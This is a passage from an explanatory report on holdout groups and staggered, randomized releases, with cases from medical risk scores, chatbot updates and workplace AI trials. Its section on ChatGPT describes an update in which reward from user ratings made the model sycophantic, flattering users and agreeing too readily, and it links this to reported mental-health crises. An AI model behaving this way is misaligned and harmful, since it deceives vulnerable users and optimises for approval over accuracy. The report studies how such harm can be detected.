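With no score, the total would be 100,000. Patients would be better off with no score than with one from a model trained on 1,000 records, and a model trained on 2,500 would only match having no score. Holding out about half or twice the best number adds only 1.5% to the total. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring toward a holdout group that is too large, because the total can rise much faster when the group is too small.

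With 10 million patients, the best holdout is about 408,000, or only 4%. A more accurate score benefits a hundred times as many people, which justifies holding out more patients, but each additional record improves the score less than the one before.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that a holdout group has a single best size under four conditions: more data always improves the score, the improvements diminish, a score is better than none only if it is well trained, and the care of held-out patients does not depend on how many there are. For many simple models, the loss from errors falls in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the size of the holdout. The best size then grows with the square root of the population size *N*, so a population four times as large needs a holdout only twice as large.

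They also compare this approach with keeping the old score or retraining it on patients whose doctors have seen it. With either alternative, the total harm from errors grows at least in proportion to the population size $N$. With holdouts and suitably frequent updates, it grows only as $N^{2/3}$, so the harm per patient shrinks as the population grows. The proof assumes that risks change gradually and unpredictably, and that more accurate scores lead to better results for patients.

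#### The pre-eclampsia example

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied the method to ASPRE, a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks itself, so doctors do not give it to everyone. They imagined a population of 5 million people with 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, so *N* is 400,000. They assumed that doctors would give aspirin to the 10% of women with the highest estimated risk, and counted each case of pre-eclampsia as a loss of 1. Because the original patient data are not public, the researchers used synthetic data to estimate how the score improves with more records.

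The best holdout size was 12,684 pregnancies, 3.2% of the total (90% confidence interval 10,811 to 14,556). The risk was 2.354% for held-out women and 2.034% for women with the updated score. The expected total was 8,177 cases over five years. A second method, which made fewer assumptions about the learning curve, gave a holdout size of 13,313 and nearly the same number of cases.

On these figures, the held-out women would have about 41 more cases than if their doctors had used the updated score. The other 387,000 women would have about 1,240 fewer cases than with no score. The benefit of the update itself is smaller, because an old score may still be better than none.

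The calculation probably overstates the harm to held-out women, because the two risks come from different groups. About 2.7% of women developed pre-eclampsia in the study used to estimate the risk without a score, compared with about 2.5% in the data used to estimate the risk with one. Using the 2.5% rate for both estimates reduces the gap between the two risks from 0.32 to about 0.12 percentage points. The holdout would then cause about 15 additional cases instead of 41, and the best holdout size would be larger.

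A holdout can be large enough to retrain a score but too small to show reliably whether the score helps. With 12,684 women held out, the minimum detectable effect is about 0.37 percentage points. The health service would have roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting a benefit of 0.32 points and little chance of detecting one of 0.12 points.

### Whether to withhold a useful score

Patients normally expect their doctor to use any information that would help them. In a holdout, the doctor goes without a useful risk score for the sake of other patients. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) discusses when this is acceptable. Aslett and a co-author, Liley, also worked on the sizing method.

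Randomized medical trials usually rely on equipoise, which is uncertainty about which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues argue that equipoise mostly can't justify withholding a risk score, because patients are worse off without a score known to improve care, and there is no reason to use one that doesn't. They accept that equipoise may exist when a score is first introduced and nobody has yet established its effects.

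That exception may cover many scores already in use. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* describes a trial in Wales that introduced a score for emergency hospital admissions to 32 general practices in random order. Across 230,099 people, emergency admissions rose by 1% and health service costs by £76 a person. Higher use of services does not prove that patients' health suffered. The practices also received training and support, so the trial did not isolate the effect of the score. But such software is meant to reduce admissions, and *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice* finds little evidence that it does.

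Uncertainty about the benefit also affects the best size of the holdout. If a perfectly trained score in the earlier example lowered costs by only 10% instead of 20%, the best holdout would rise from 21% to about 36% of the 100,000 patients, because each held-out patient would lose less and the model would need more records before it was better than having no score.

#### Chronic risks and emergencies

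Chislett and colleagues think whether it is acceptable to withhold a risk score from some patients depends on what the score predicts. SPARRA, used in Scotland, estimates a person's risk of emergency admission over the next year. General practitioners consider it with other information and usually have time to act, so withholding it would probably do little immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model, used in American hospitals, checks patients every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis, which can kill quickly. Chislett and colleagues would reject a holdout there even with consent, partly because patients that ill cannot freely give it.

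Their argument against withholding the sepsis alerts assumes that the alerts work. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that, in a test at a large academic hospital, the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations. These results weaken the assumption, but some of the patients the model does identify might die without an alert. The conflict is hardest to resolve for scores like this one because, as Chislett and colleagues observe, the more dangerous it is to withhold a score, the more damage an inaccurate update can do.

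#### Consent and the choice of patients

A simple random sample gives the best training data, but only if the health service does not ask for consent, because patients who agree will differ from those who refuse. In Britain, doctors may use a score without a patient's consent, and the law does not necessarily require consent to train a model on health records. Chislett and colleagues argue that withholding a score may be ethically different from using one, because withholding it does not serve the patient's interests. Like Facebook users with fewer content-quality controls, patients might never know what had been withheld, although their doctors could still offer them every treatment.

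A holdout of volunteers better respects people's choices. But if healthier and wealthier people are more likely to volunteer, a new model trained on their data may be inaccurate for everyone else, including people who had no say.

The health service could also hold out whole hospitals or regions at random. Everyone in the same place would then receive the same standard of care, though the standard would differ between places. Doctors who have used a score for years may learn which patients it rates highly and treat similar held-out patients accordingly. This contamination is less likely if all of a doctor's patients are held out. However, a few hospitals may not represent the whole population.

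#### Rotating the holdout

Drawing a new holdout group at regular intervals spreads the burden of going without a score across more patients. If a health service keeps the same 5% of patients without a score for ten years, those patients bear the whole burden. If it draws a new 5% at random each year, about 40% of patients will spend at least one year without a score, but few will spend more than two.

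Rotation works well for retraining if the outcome appears quickly and earlier scores no longer affect the patient's care. Pregnancy largely meets both conditions, because the outcome is known within months and each pregnancy needs a new decision about aspirin, but high blood pressure does not. If half of the newly held-out patients in the clinic example are still taking the drug because of last year's score, the group's average risk will be 12.5% instead of 20%, and the retrained model will again underestimate risk. The clinic could wait for this carry-over to fade before using their records, but then each patient would go without a score for longer.

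Rotation also makes slow harm harder to find. If relying on a score gradually weakened doctors' judgement, or led to treatment that caused side effects after five years, a group held out for one year could not show the full difference. A permanent holdout group could reveal it, but its members would go without the benefit of the score the whole time.

#### Excluding high-risk patients

Another way to reduce the harm is to give a score to everyone who seems to be at high risk and hold out only the rest, but high-risk patients are the people whose treatment distorts the records. If the clinic excluded everyone with high blood pressure from its holdout, the new model would have no untreated examples of them and would have to extrapolate from healthier people or use the misleading 5%. The measured effect would also apply only to low-risk patients, whose care the score hardly changes.

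A compromise is to hold out a smaller share of high-risk patients and give each of them more weight in the analysis. If the clinic held out 1% of high-risk patients and 10% of the others, each high-risk patient in the holdout group would count ten times as much as each of the others. This can remove the bias, but the clinic would hold out only ten of its 1,000 patients with high blood pressure. It would expect two cases among them, which is far too few for a reliable estimate. A large health service would have enough patients.

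The health service could also exclude a clearly defined group, such as women who have had pre-eclampsia, from both the holdout and the score. Doctors would treat them according to guidelines, and the model would remain valid for everyone else.

### Scotland's update without a holdout

Published examples of health services using a holdout to retrain a score are hard to find. Chislett and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the practice was not yet standard. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues have released free software, *OptHoldoutSize*, that calculates the best holdout size, but their pre-eclampsia holdout is a proposal, not a trial on patients.

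Scotland's SPARRA score, which predicts emergency admissions, shows what can happen when a health service has not planned for an update. Public Health Scotland has calculated the third version every month for almost the entire population since 2012 or 2013, and GPs across the country can see it. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) built a fourth version from the records of about 4.8 million people. The 50,000 people at highest risk according to the fourth version included about 4,000 more who were later admitted than the 50,000 at highest risk according to the third.

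The records came from 2013 to 2018, when GPs could already act on the old score. The researchers could not observe what would have happened without that score, so they could not tell how far the new one underestimated the risk of people whom GPs had helped. As a safeguard, they proposed showing GPs the higher of the two scores. If the new score put a patient's risk at 5% because treatment had worked, and the old score put it at 20%, the GP would see 20%.

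This protects patients from a falsely low score, but it also stops a score from ever falling below the old model's estimate. If better living conditions reduced a patient's untreated risk from 20% to 8%, the GP would still see 20%. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider the method satisfactory for one update but untenable in the longer term, and they recommend that health services decide how to update a score before they start using it.

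## Randomized releases of chatbot versions

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to ChatGPT on a small number of users, found that they liked it and released it to everyone. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the chatbot had become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the update changed in GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers with reward signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. One new signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. This and other changes had each looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

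OpenAI also tested the combined model with an A/B test and offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts. The offline results generally looked good, but none of the offline evaluations used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. The A/B test recorded thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that users preferred the new version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response.

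OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. Users complained immediately, and by Sunday the company had decided the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Running the same A/B test for longer might not have changed the decision, because flattery raised the ratings and return visits that OpenAI was counting and could have kept them high for months. OpenAI needed to measure different things as well as run the test for longer. It has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its launch process and block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

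### What a longer holdout could have measured

The public had HH for only about four days, so no holdout could have measured its slow effects. But the version that OpenAI restored, which staff called GG, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI had released GG in late March and did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August. If OpenAI had kept a random group of users on the version from before late March, it would have had a comparison group for more than four months.

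OpenAI later produced figures that help to show how large such a group would have to be. After releasing GPT-5, it analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. Another measure, heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, applied to 0.15%. By the square-root shortcut from the first section, these are roughly the smallest rises that a holdout could reliably detect:

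| People held out | Signs of psychosis or mania (0.07%) | Heightened attachment (0.15%) | An outcome that affects 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 33% | 23% | Too few cases |
| 1 million | 11% | 7% | 89% |
| 8 million (1% of users) | 4% | 3% | 31% |

Many of the 560,000 people would have had symptoms anyway, so the figure is not a count of people ChatGPT harmed. If 0.070% of held-out users and 0.077% of everyone else showed such signs, OpenAI could attribute about 55,000 cases to the newer version.

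However, conversations alone would be an unreliable measure of harm. A chatbot that offers to help people talk to spirits will prompt more strange conversation even from someone whose mental health has not worsened. People who use it more also write more text in which signs of harm can appear. OpenAI would have needed to survey both groups, including people who had stopped using ChatGPT, about their sleep, relationships and mental health.

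Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation at the time, but not yet for psychological distress. If OpenAI had kept a holdout group and its records, researchers could have gone back to look for signs of distress, just as they went back to study Twitter's chronological group.

#### Evidence without a comparison group

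The journalists found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Transcripts can show what the chatbot wrote to these people, but nobody can tell from these cases alone how often such crises would have happened without ChatGPT.

Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, looked for slower changes in 137,154 posts on a Reddit forum about the chatbot. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and about emotional attachment to it began to increase soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Their monitoring method could have detected the increase by October 2024, six months before the withdrawn update. A two-week test at launch would probably have missed it, because the trend took five months to become clear.

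But ChatGPT had also gained a memory feature in April 2024 and a more humanlike voice in July. People who post on Reddit are not typical users, and what they choose to post about can change while their use of the chatbot stays the same. Dai and colleagues make no formal causal claim. If, from May 2024, OpenAI had kept a random group of users on the previous model but given them the other features, it could have measured how much of the rise GPT-4o caused.

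A holdout would also help interpret the finding that heavy users fare worse. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found the worst mental and social outcomes among those who used ChatGPT most. OpenAI describes such associations as correlations, not causes. A holdout comparison would avoid confounding, and heavier use would be one of the outcomes measured.

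Switching people to a new version can have effects of its own. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users said they felt they had lost a friend. Dai and colleagues found 1,332 posts from the following week with complaints about the change, and at least 30% of the posts involved emotional engagement with the chatbot. A comparison made that week would have mixed the effects of GPT-5 with distress at losing GPT-4o. Researchers could separate the two by also assigning new accounts to each version, because new users have no earlier version to miss.

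#### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has started to preview how a new model will behave by using real conversations from an earlier release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes the method, which keeps the earlier part of a conversation fixed and has the new model write the next reply. This could reveal sycophantic replies before anyone receives them. It cannot measure what people would do next, such as write back more often, stop seeing friends or act on bad advice, because the person in the old conversation never saw the new reply.

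### Random and non-random stages of a release

An ordinary phased launch has no random comparison group. In Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Velocity*, Microsoft researchers describe a "controlled rollout", which adds an A/B test at every stage:

| Stage | Number of users | Length | Change the test aims to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and staff volunteers | Up to several hundred | Days to a week | About 10% |
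| Other staff | Hundreds to thousands | Up to a week | About 10% |
| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | About 1–3% |
| General public | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | 0.5% or less |

At each stage, a random share of users gets the new version. If crashes, usage and other measures meet criteria set in advance, Microsoft gives the new version to everyone at that stage and starts another test at the next stage. Small early tests can find severe faults while few people are exposed, and larger ones can find subtler problems.

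Microsoft tested a new default view for the Word app on Android phones. Most volunteers who sent feedback liked it because it made editing easier. But only about 30% of users edited documents, and in the test, use fell among the rest, who only read them. Microsoft redesigned the feature. With GPT-4o, the randomized test had favourable results while expert testers noticed the problem, so companies need both randomized tests and testers' feedback.

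Controlled rollout is better at detecting faults than at detecting harm that develops slowly. Most comparisons last no more than a month, because Microsoft gives the comparison group the new version as soon as a stage ends. Microsoft could turn the final stage into a holdout by keeping a small share of the general public on the old version after that stage ends.

It is also harder to decide whether to proceed with a rollout when the product is an AI model. Burns (2025), in *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, points out that a new model is rarely clearly working or clearly broken. It improves some answers and worsens others, so a company has to measure the overall effect across many users.

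#### Access for selected users

In AI policy, "staged release" often means something different from a randomized release. OpenAI used the term in 2019 for its language model GPT-2, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months to look for problems before releasing the largest. According to *Staged release*, the term has no precise meaning for models that people can use only through a company's servers. It may mean giving access to a few users at first, or withholding some functions.

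Developers may choose early users because they are trusted, have relevant expertise or work for a government that wants to test the model. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 partners before it released GPT-5.5, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Such testers can find dangerous abilities and security flaws that ordinary users would not look for. But they differ from the public, so comparing their well-being or work with that of later users would not show the model's effects.

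A company can also create non-random groups by releasing a feature to different types of customer at different times. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code, its programming agent, so that software instead of the user approves most of the agent's actions. Individual and team plans got the new default first, while it remained optional for large organisations (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Among business customers who had adopted the feature, its users completed about 25% more code changes. Anthropic does not present this as a randomized result, and the most productive programmers may have adopted the feature soonest.

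Anthropic's safety evidence came partly from a separate controlled study, in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the automatic check blocked 89%. The study provided strong evidence about approval decisions within a session, but it could not show whether programmers who rely on the check for a year get worse at noticing dangerous commands. Anthropic could have studied that by giving the new default to a random share of eligible users first.

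### What AI developers disclose

AI companies have the means to run randomized releases. OpenAI tested GPT-4o on live users, and in September 2025 it announced that it was buying Statsig. *OpenAI Acquires Statsig, Names Its Founder CTO of Applications* (Bowden, 2025) describes Statsig as a platform for A/B tests and for switching features on and off. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of growth said one change was a test on around 2% of new sign-ups.

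AI companies publish much less about the results. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update omits the number of people in the A/B test, its length, and any figures for its outcomes. OpenAI disclosed more about GPT-5. The prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paid users in early A/B tests, according to the GPT-5 system card as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. These figures describe the chatbot's replies, not what happened to the people who read them.

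*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough survey of disclosure, scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, and the use and impact of models after release was among the areas where companies disclosed least. The indicators cover the stages of a release and the log of changes to a model, but not whether the company chose early users at random or kept anyone on an older version as a holdout group.

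No leading AI developer appears to have published results from a holdout lasting several months. Some may have private holdouts, as Facebook did for nearly nine years before researchers surveyed its ad-free group. But outsiders cannot use a private holdout to check whether a chatbot is harming people.

### A release in four steps

A company that wants everyone to have a new version within a year can still create a comparison lasting several months. Suppose it divides its users at random into four groups and gives them the version at months 0, 3, 6 and 9. Suppose also that the version causes one unit of harm per person for each month of exposure, and that nothing else changes. The total harm in each group would then be:

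| Month | Group A (starts at 0) | Group B (starts at 3) | Group C (starts at 6) | Group D (starts at 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

At month 9, just before group D starts, the difference between A and D is nine units, the full effect of nine months' exposure. After that, no untreated group remains, so the difference at month 12 is still nine units, although A has now suffered 12 units of harm.

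An analyst could recover the missing three units by assuming that D's first three months had the same effect as A's, which the company measured at month 3. Adding three to nine gives the right answer of 12. The assumption would be wrong if the company had changed the version in the meantime, or if people had become warier of chatbots. With a fifth group that never gets the version, the analyst wouldn't need the assumption.

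The groups need not be equal in size. A company with 100 million users could give the version to 97 million immediately and hold back three groups of a million each. If an outcome ordinarily affected 1 in 1,000 people every three months, the smallest detectable rise over each three-month period would be about 5% with all three groups waiting, 6% with two and 9% with one. The comparison would therefore be least precise when the harm had had the longest time to build. Making the last group the largest would reduce this loss of precision.

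#### A comparison that hides the harm

Group B starts at month 3 and has three units of harm by month 6. An analyst might compare this rise with the change in group A over the same months, on the reasoning that A's version did not change. But A's harm also rises by three, from three to six:

$$(3 - 0) - (6 - 3) = 0$$

The calculation gives zero because the comparison group consists of people whom the version is still harming. Using group D, whose harm does not change, gives the correct result, 3 − 0 = 3.

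If the harm accelerates, the error can be worse. Suppose people have 3 units of harm after 3 months of exposure and 12 after 6. Between months 3 and 6, B's harm rises by 3 and A's by 9, so comparing B with A gives −6, which makes a harmful version look protective.

A common regression method makes such comparisons automatically. It estimates a single effect after adjusting for constant differences between groups and for changes over time that affect all groups equally. Applied to the table above, it gives an effect of 1.5 units, whereas the average harm across all exposed entries is 6 units. The method gives some of the largest harms, such as group A's at month 12, a negative weight.

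Economists have developed several estimators that avoid the problem. Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator compares each group only with people who have not yet started or never will, and averages the results. Sun and Abraham's compares each group with the never-treated group or the last group to start. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess's uses only untreated observations to predict what would have happened to the exposed groups without the version. If the company chose the dates at random, Roth and Sant'Anna's estimator, described in the first section, can give more precise results. None of these methods can make up for the lack of an untreated group after month 9 without further assumptions.

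### Obstacles to keeping people on an old version

#### Frequent updates

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, about one every two and a half months. In a nine-month staggered release, several newer versions would be ready before group D started. The company is unlikely to make everyone wait for them. If it instead keeps updating the groups that have already started, the comparison measures the effect of staying up to date, much as a cumulative holdout does, and does not show which update caused a harm.

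One solution is to keep a new random group of users on the old version at each update. If 1% of users stayed on each old version for nine months, the company would be running about four old versions at once, for about 4% of its users. Comparing people kept on one version with people kept on the next would measure the effect of the update between the two versions.

Anthropic's experience in spring 2026 shows why randomized releases could be useful. Users complained that Claude Code had become worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes. On 4 March the company reduced the default amount of reasoning, on 26 March it introduced a bug that erased the model's earlier reasoning, and on 16 April it told the model to write shorter answers. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad,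 inconsistent decline. At first, the company could not easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce.

Anthropic could have separated the three effects by holding back a group of users from each change, provided that it froze the software and its instructions for them as well as the model. The company has promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before wider release. It does not say whether it will choose the early users at random.

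#### Rival chatbots

People on an old version can easily open a competitor's chatbot. Fortune reported that some of Claude Code's heaviest users said they had cancelled their subscriptions during the 2026 problems. Someone kept on a year-old model would have even more reason to switch.

Suppose a new version raises the rate of some harm by 20%, and 30% of held-out users switch to a rival that has the same effect. Under the dilution rule, the measured rise falls to 14%, so the company needs about twice as many people to detect it. A rival that is more harmful than the new version could make the new version look safe.

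The company cannot see what people do on a rival's service. It could survey a random sample of both groups, including people who have switched or left, about all the chatbots they use. If rivals have very similar effects, a single company's holdout can measure what its update added, but it provides little evidence about the effect of using chatbots at all.

#### Cost and security

Keeping an old model running requires separate computing capacity and engineers to maintain it. Companies save money by processing many people's requests together, so serving a small group costs more per person. This may matter little for ChatGPT, since 1% of its 800 million weekly users is eight million people, but it would matter more for a smaller company. Storing a retired model's files is much cheaper than serving it to the public, but it provides no comparison group while the new version is in use.

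Old versions may also lack protections that newer ones have. In Anthropic's controlled study, the automatic check stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did, so keeping programmers on manual approval for a year would expose them to mistakes that the company knows how to prevent. Keeping vulnerable people on GPT-4o after the release of GPT-5, which experts consider safer, would raise the same objection. In March 2025, however, people kept on the older version would have avoided the more sycophantic ones.

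The company can reduce the risk by withholding only the new model and giving everyone new security fixes and crisis protections on the same day. The experiment then no longer measures the effect of those protections, and each fix makes the two versions more alike. The company would also need a dated record of the fixes.

#### Release schedules

A long trial cannot finish before most releases. A researcher's post published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes an eight-week trial with 153 participants that tested whether AI helps novices with biology lab work. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Setting it up and running it took four people more than a year. AI companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release.

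The researcher proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that companies apply to every model. The plan would work only if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards or withdraw it after release. Companies can do this with ChatGPT and Claude, which run on the companies' servers, but they cannot withdraw a model they have published for anyone to download.

A holdout fits a commercial schedule better than a trial before launch because the company can release the new version to 99% of users on the planned day. By the time the results are available, most people may no longer use that version. The results would still be relevant if the harm came from something that later versions retain, such as memory of past conversations or training on users' ratings. They would also show whether the two-week test's measurements had predicted the effect at nine months.

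## AI tools introduced in waves at work

Employers often give a new AI tool to some workers months before others because licences, money or trainers are scarce. The workers still waiting can serve as a comparison group at little extra cost. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run experiments on how AI affects human performance. One called phased rollouts an underused source of evidence, since companies can rarely give everybody a new technology at once.

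### Customer-support agents

In late 2020 and early 2021, a large American software company gave some of its customer-support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during text chats. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 received the assistant.

Agents did not receive the assistant in random order. Each agent first needed a three-hour training session, only two people taught these sessions, and managers decided who attended. Before receiving the assistant, agents resolved 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never received it. The researchers estimated a 24% gain from the assistant when they adjusted only for date and location, and a 15% gain when they also adjusted for lasting differences between agents and for experience.

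The lower figure still relies on the parallel-trends assumption. A randomized pilot with about 50 agents could have tested that assumption, but the researchers had no record of who was in its control group. They instead compared the 22 treated agents with other colleagues and found a gain of similar size.

The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems an hour. The most skilled fifth gained nothing, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond suggest that in the long term, later versions of the assistant might have fewer original solutions to learn from, because it had learned from the best agents' conversations and those agents were increasingly following its suggestions. Few of the records extend more than five months after an agent started using the assistant, which is too short a time to show such a decline.

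In early 2024, Alibaba ran a randomized test of a similar assistant, giving it to 2,895 newly hired agents and withholding it from another 3,045 for four weeks. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with access identified customers' problems 8% faster and received slightly higher ratings. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change. But among the best-rated fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back.

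Alibaba gave the assistant to all its agents the day after the four-week test ended. Agents had used it more and more during the test, so its effects may still have been changing. Without a comparison group, Alibaba could no longer measure whether its best agents adapted or got worse.

Both studies measured the work of individual agents, so they do not show what happens to a company's staff as a whole. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond note that a company might hire more beginners because the assistant makes them productive, or might develop a system that replaces agents altogether. They had no data on wages, hiring or total demand for labour.

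### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot adds AI to Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. When it was new, each firm could buy at most 300 licences, and Microsoft persuaded 66 large firms to distribute some of theirs by lottery. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues followed 7,137 workers for six months. About half of the workers had received a licence.

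Workers with a Copilot licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, a fall of 11%. The estimated reduction was 3.6 hours for those who used Copilot in more than half the weeks. Time in meetings did not change significantly, although the standard error implies that the study could have detected a change as small as about eight minutes a week.

Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle email on their own but need their colleagues' agreement to have shorter or fewer meetings. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. Participants with more Copilot-using colleagues showed no clear difference, but even in that group only 37% of close colleagues had a licence on average.

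Like an ordinary holdout, the experiment could not measure what happens when a whole organisation changes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing the unit of randomization to match how effects spread. For meetings, that would mean giving Copilot to everyone in randomly chosen departments.

The comparison between individuals was also imperfect because some workers in the control group obtained licences anyway, and anyone could use ChatGPT. Microsoft's data included how long people spent on their work but not what they wrote, so the study could not detect a fall in quality.

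Most firms left their highest-priority workers out of the lottery because every participant had a 50% chance of getting no licence, according to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same experiment. The results may therefore not apply to the people whom employers most wanted to have the tool.

### The petition site Change.org

In 2023, the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of a cause. It launched the tool fully in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks earlier than in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues used this gap to measure the tool's effects in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2026).

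The median petition grew by 54 words, from 110, and petitions became 23% more similar to one another on a measure of meaning and wording. Independent raters judged petitions from the period when the tool was available to be better written and more persuasive. But the petitions were no more successful. The share that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval of −6.4 to +1.3.

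This result rules out a large improvement, but the tool could still have done moderate harm. The interval implies a minimum detectable effect of about five percentage points, and only about 35% of petitions received a comment.

Petitions compete for readers, so an A/B test of individual users would overstate the tool's benefit if users with the tool gained signatures at the expense of other petitions. Comparing countries largely avoids this problem, because competing petitions are mostly in the same country and their gains and losses cancel out. Corpus and colleagues therefore describe their result as an effect on the platform and do not estimate how much the tool helped or hurt its individual users.

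The main analysis had only one comparison country, Australia, so anything unusual there during those eleven weeks could have distorted the result. However, an analysis that added New Zealand and India gave similar estimates.

The researchers also looked at people who had written two petitions. Among those who had the tool only for the second, the share of petitions with an early comment fell from 40.5% for the first to 35.7% for the second. This is weak evidence that the tool caused harm, because second petitions tended to do worse in every group, and the estimated fall was larger among people who had the tool both times.

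Eleven weeks was also too short to show whether readers would gradually lose trust in petitions that sounded alike. By early 2026, Change.org's home page no longer offered some visitors the choice of starting a petition without AI.

### METR's two trials with programmers

METR's experiments on software developers show how quickly a comparison without AI can become difficult to maintain. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial, which involved 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers then randomly decided whether AI could be used for each one. Fixing the list first prevented developers from choosing different tasks once they knew they could use AI.

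Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. Before the trial, they predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that AI had reduced their time by 20%.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these estimates:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
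|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates suggest that AI had begun to save time, but both intervals in the second trial include zero. METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the size of the effect, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant wrote, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

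#### The direction of the bias

Developers were most reluctant to risk losing AI on tasks where they expected it to help most. If their expectations were even roughly right, the trial missed the tasks where AI would have saved the most time, and its estimates of the time saved are too small. METR also regards its estimates as a likely lower bound on the benefit.

Withholding a task before the random draw does not bias the comparison among the remaining tasks, but it makes those tasks unrepresentative. Abandoning a task after the draw is more damaging because the two groups of tasks are then no longer comparable. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandoned the longest of these tasks, the average time without AI would look too short, which would again hide some of AI's benefit.

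Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent completed a task, and found it hard to report how much time the task had taken. The times they reported could be too high or too low.

#### The cut in pay

METR had also reduced developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which is another possible explanation for the refusals. Suppose a developer values her time at $100 an hour and has a task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Without AI, she would spend 18 more hours on the task, which she values at $1,800. METR would pay her $2,700 for those hours at the old rate but only $900 at the new one. The cut could therefore lead her to withhold the task even if her view of AI had not changed.

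In this example, lower pay removes the same high-benefit tasks that enthusiasm for AI would, so it biases the estimate in the same direction. Lower pay could also have discouraged busy developers for reasons unrelated to AI, with unpredictable effects. Based on interviews and surveys, METR believed that rising expectations of AI were the main cause. It could have measured the role of pay directly by offering randomly chosen developers the old rate.

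### How refusal hides both benefit and harm

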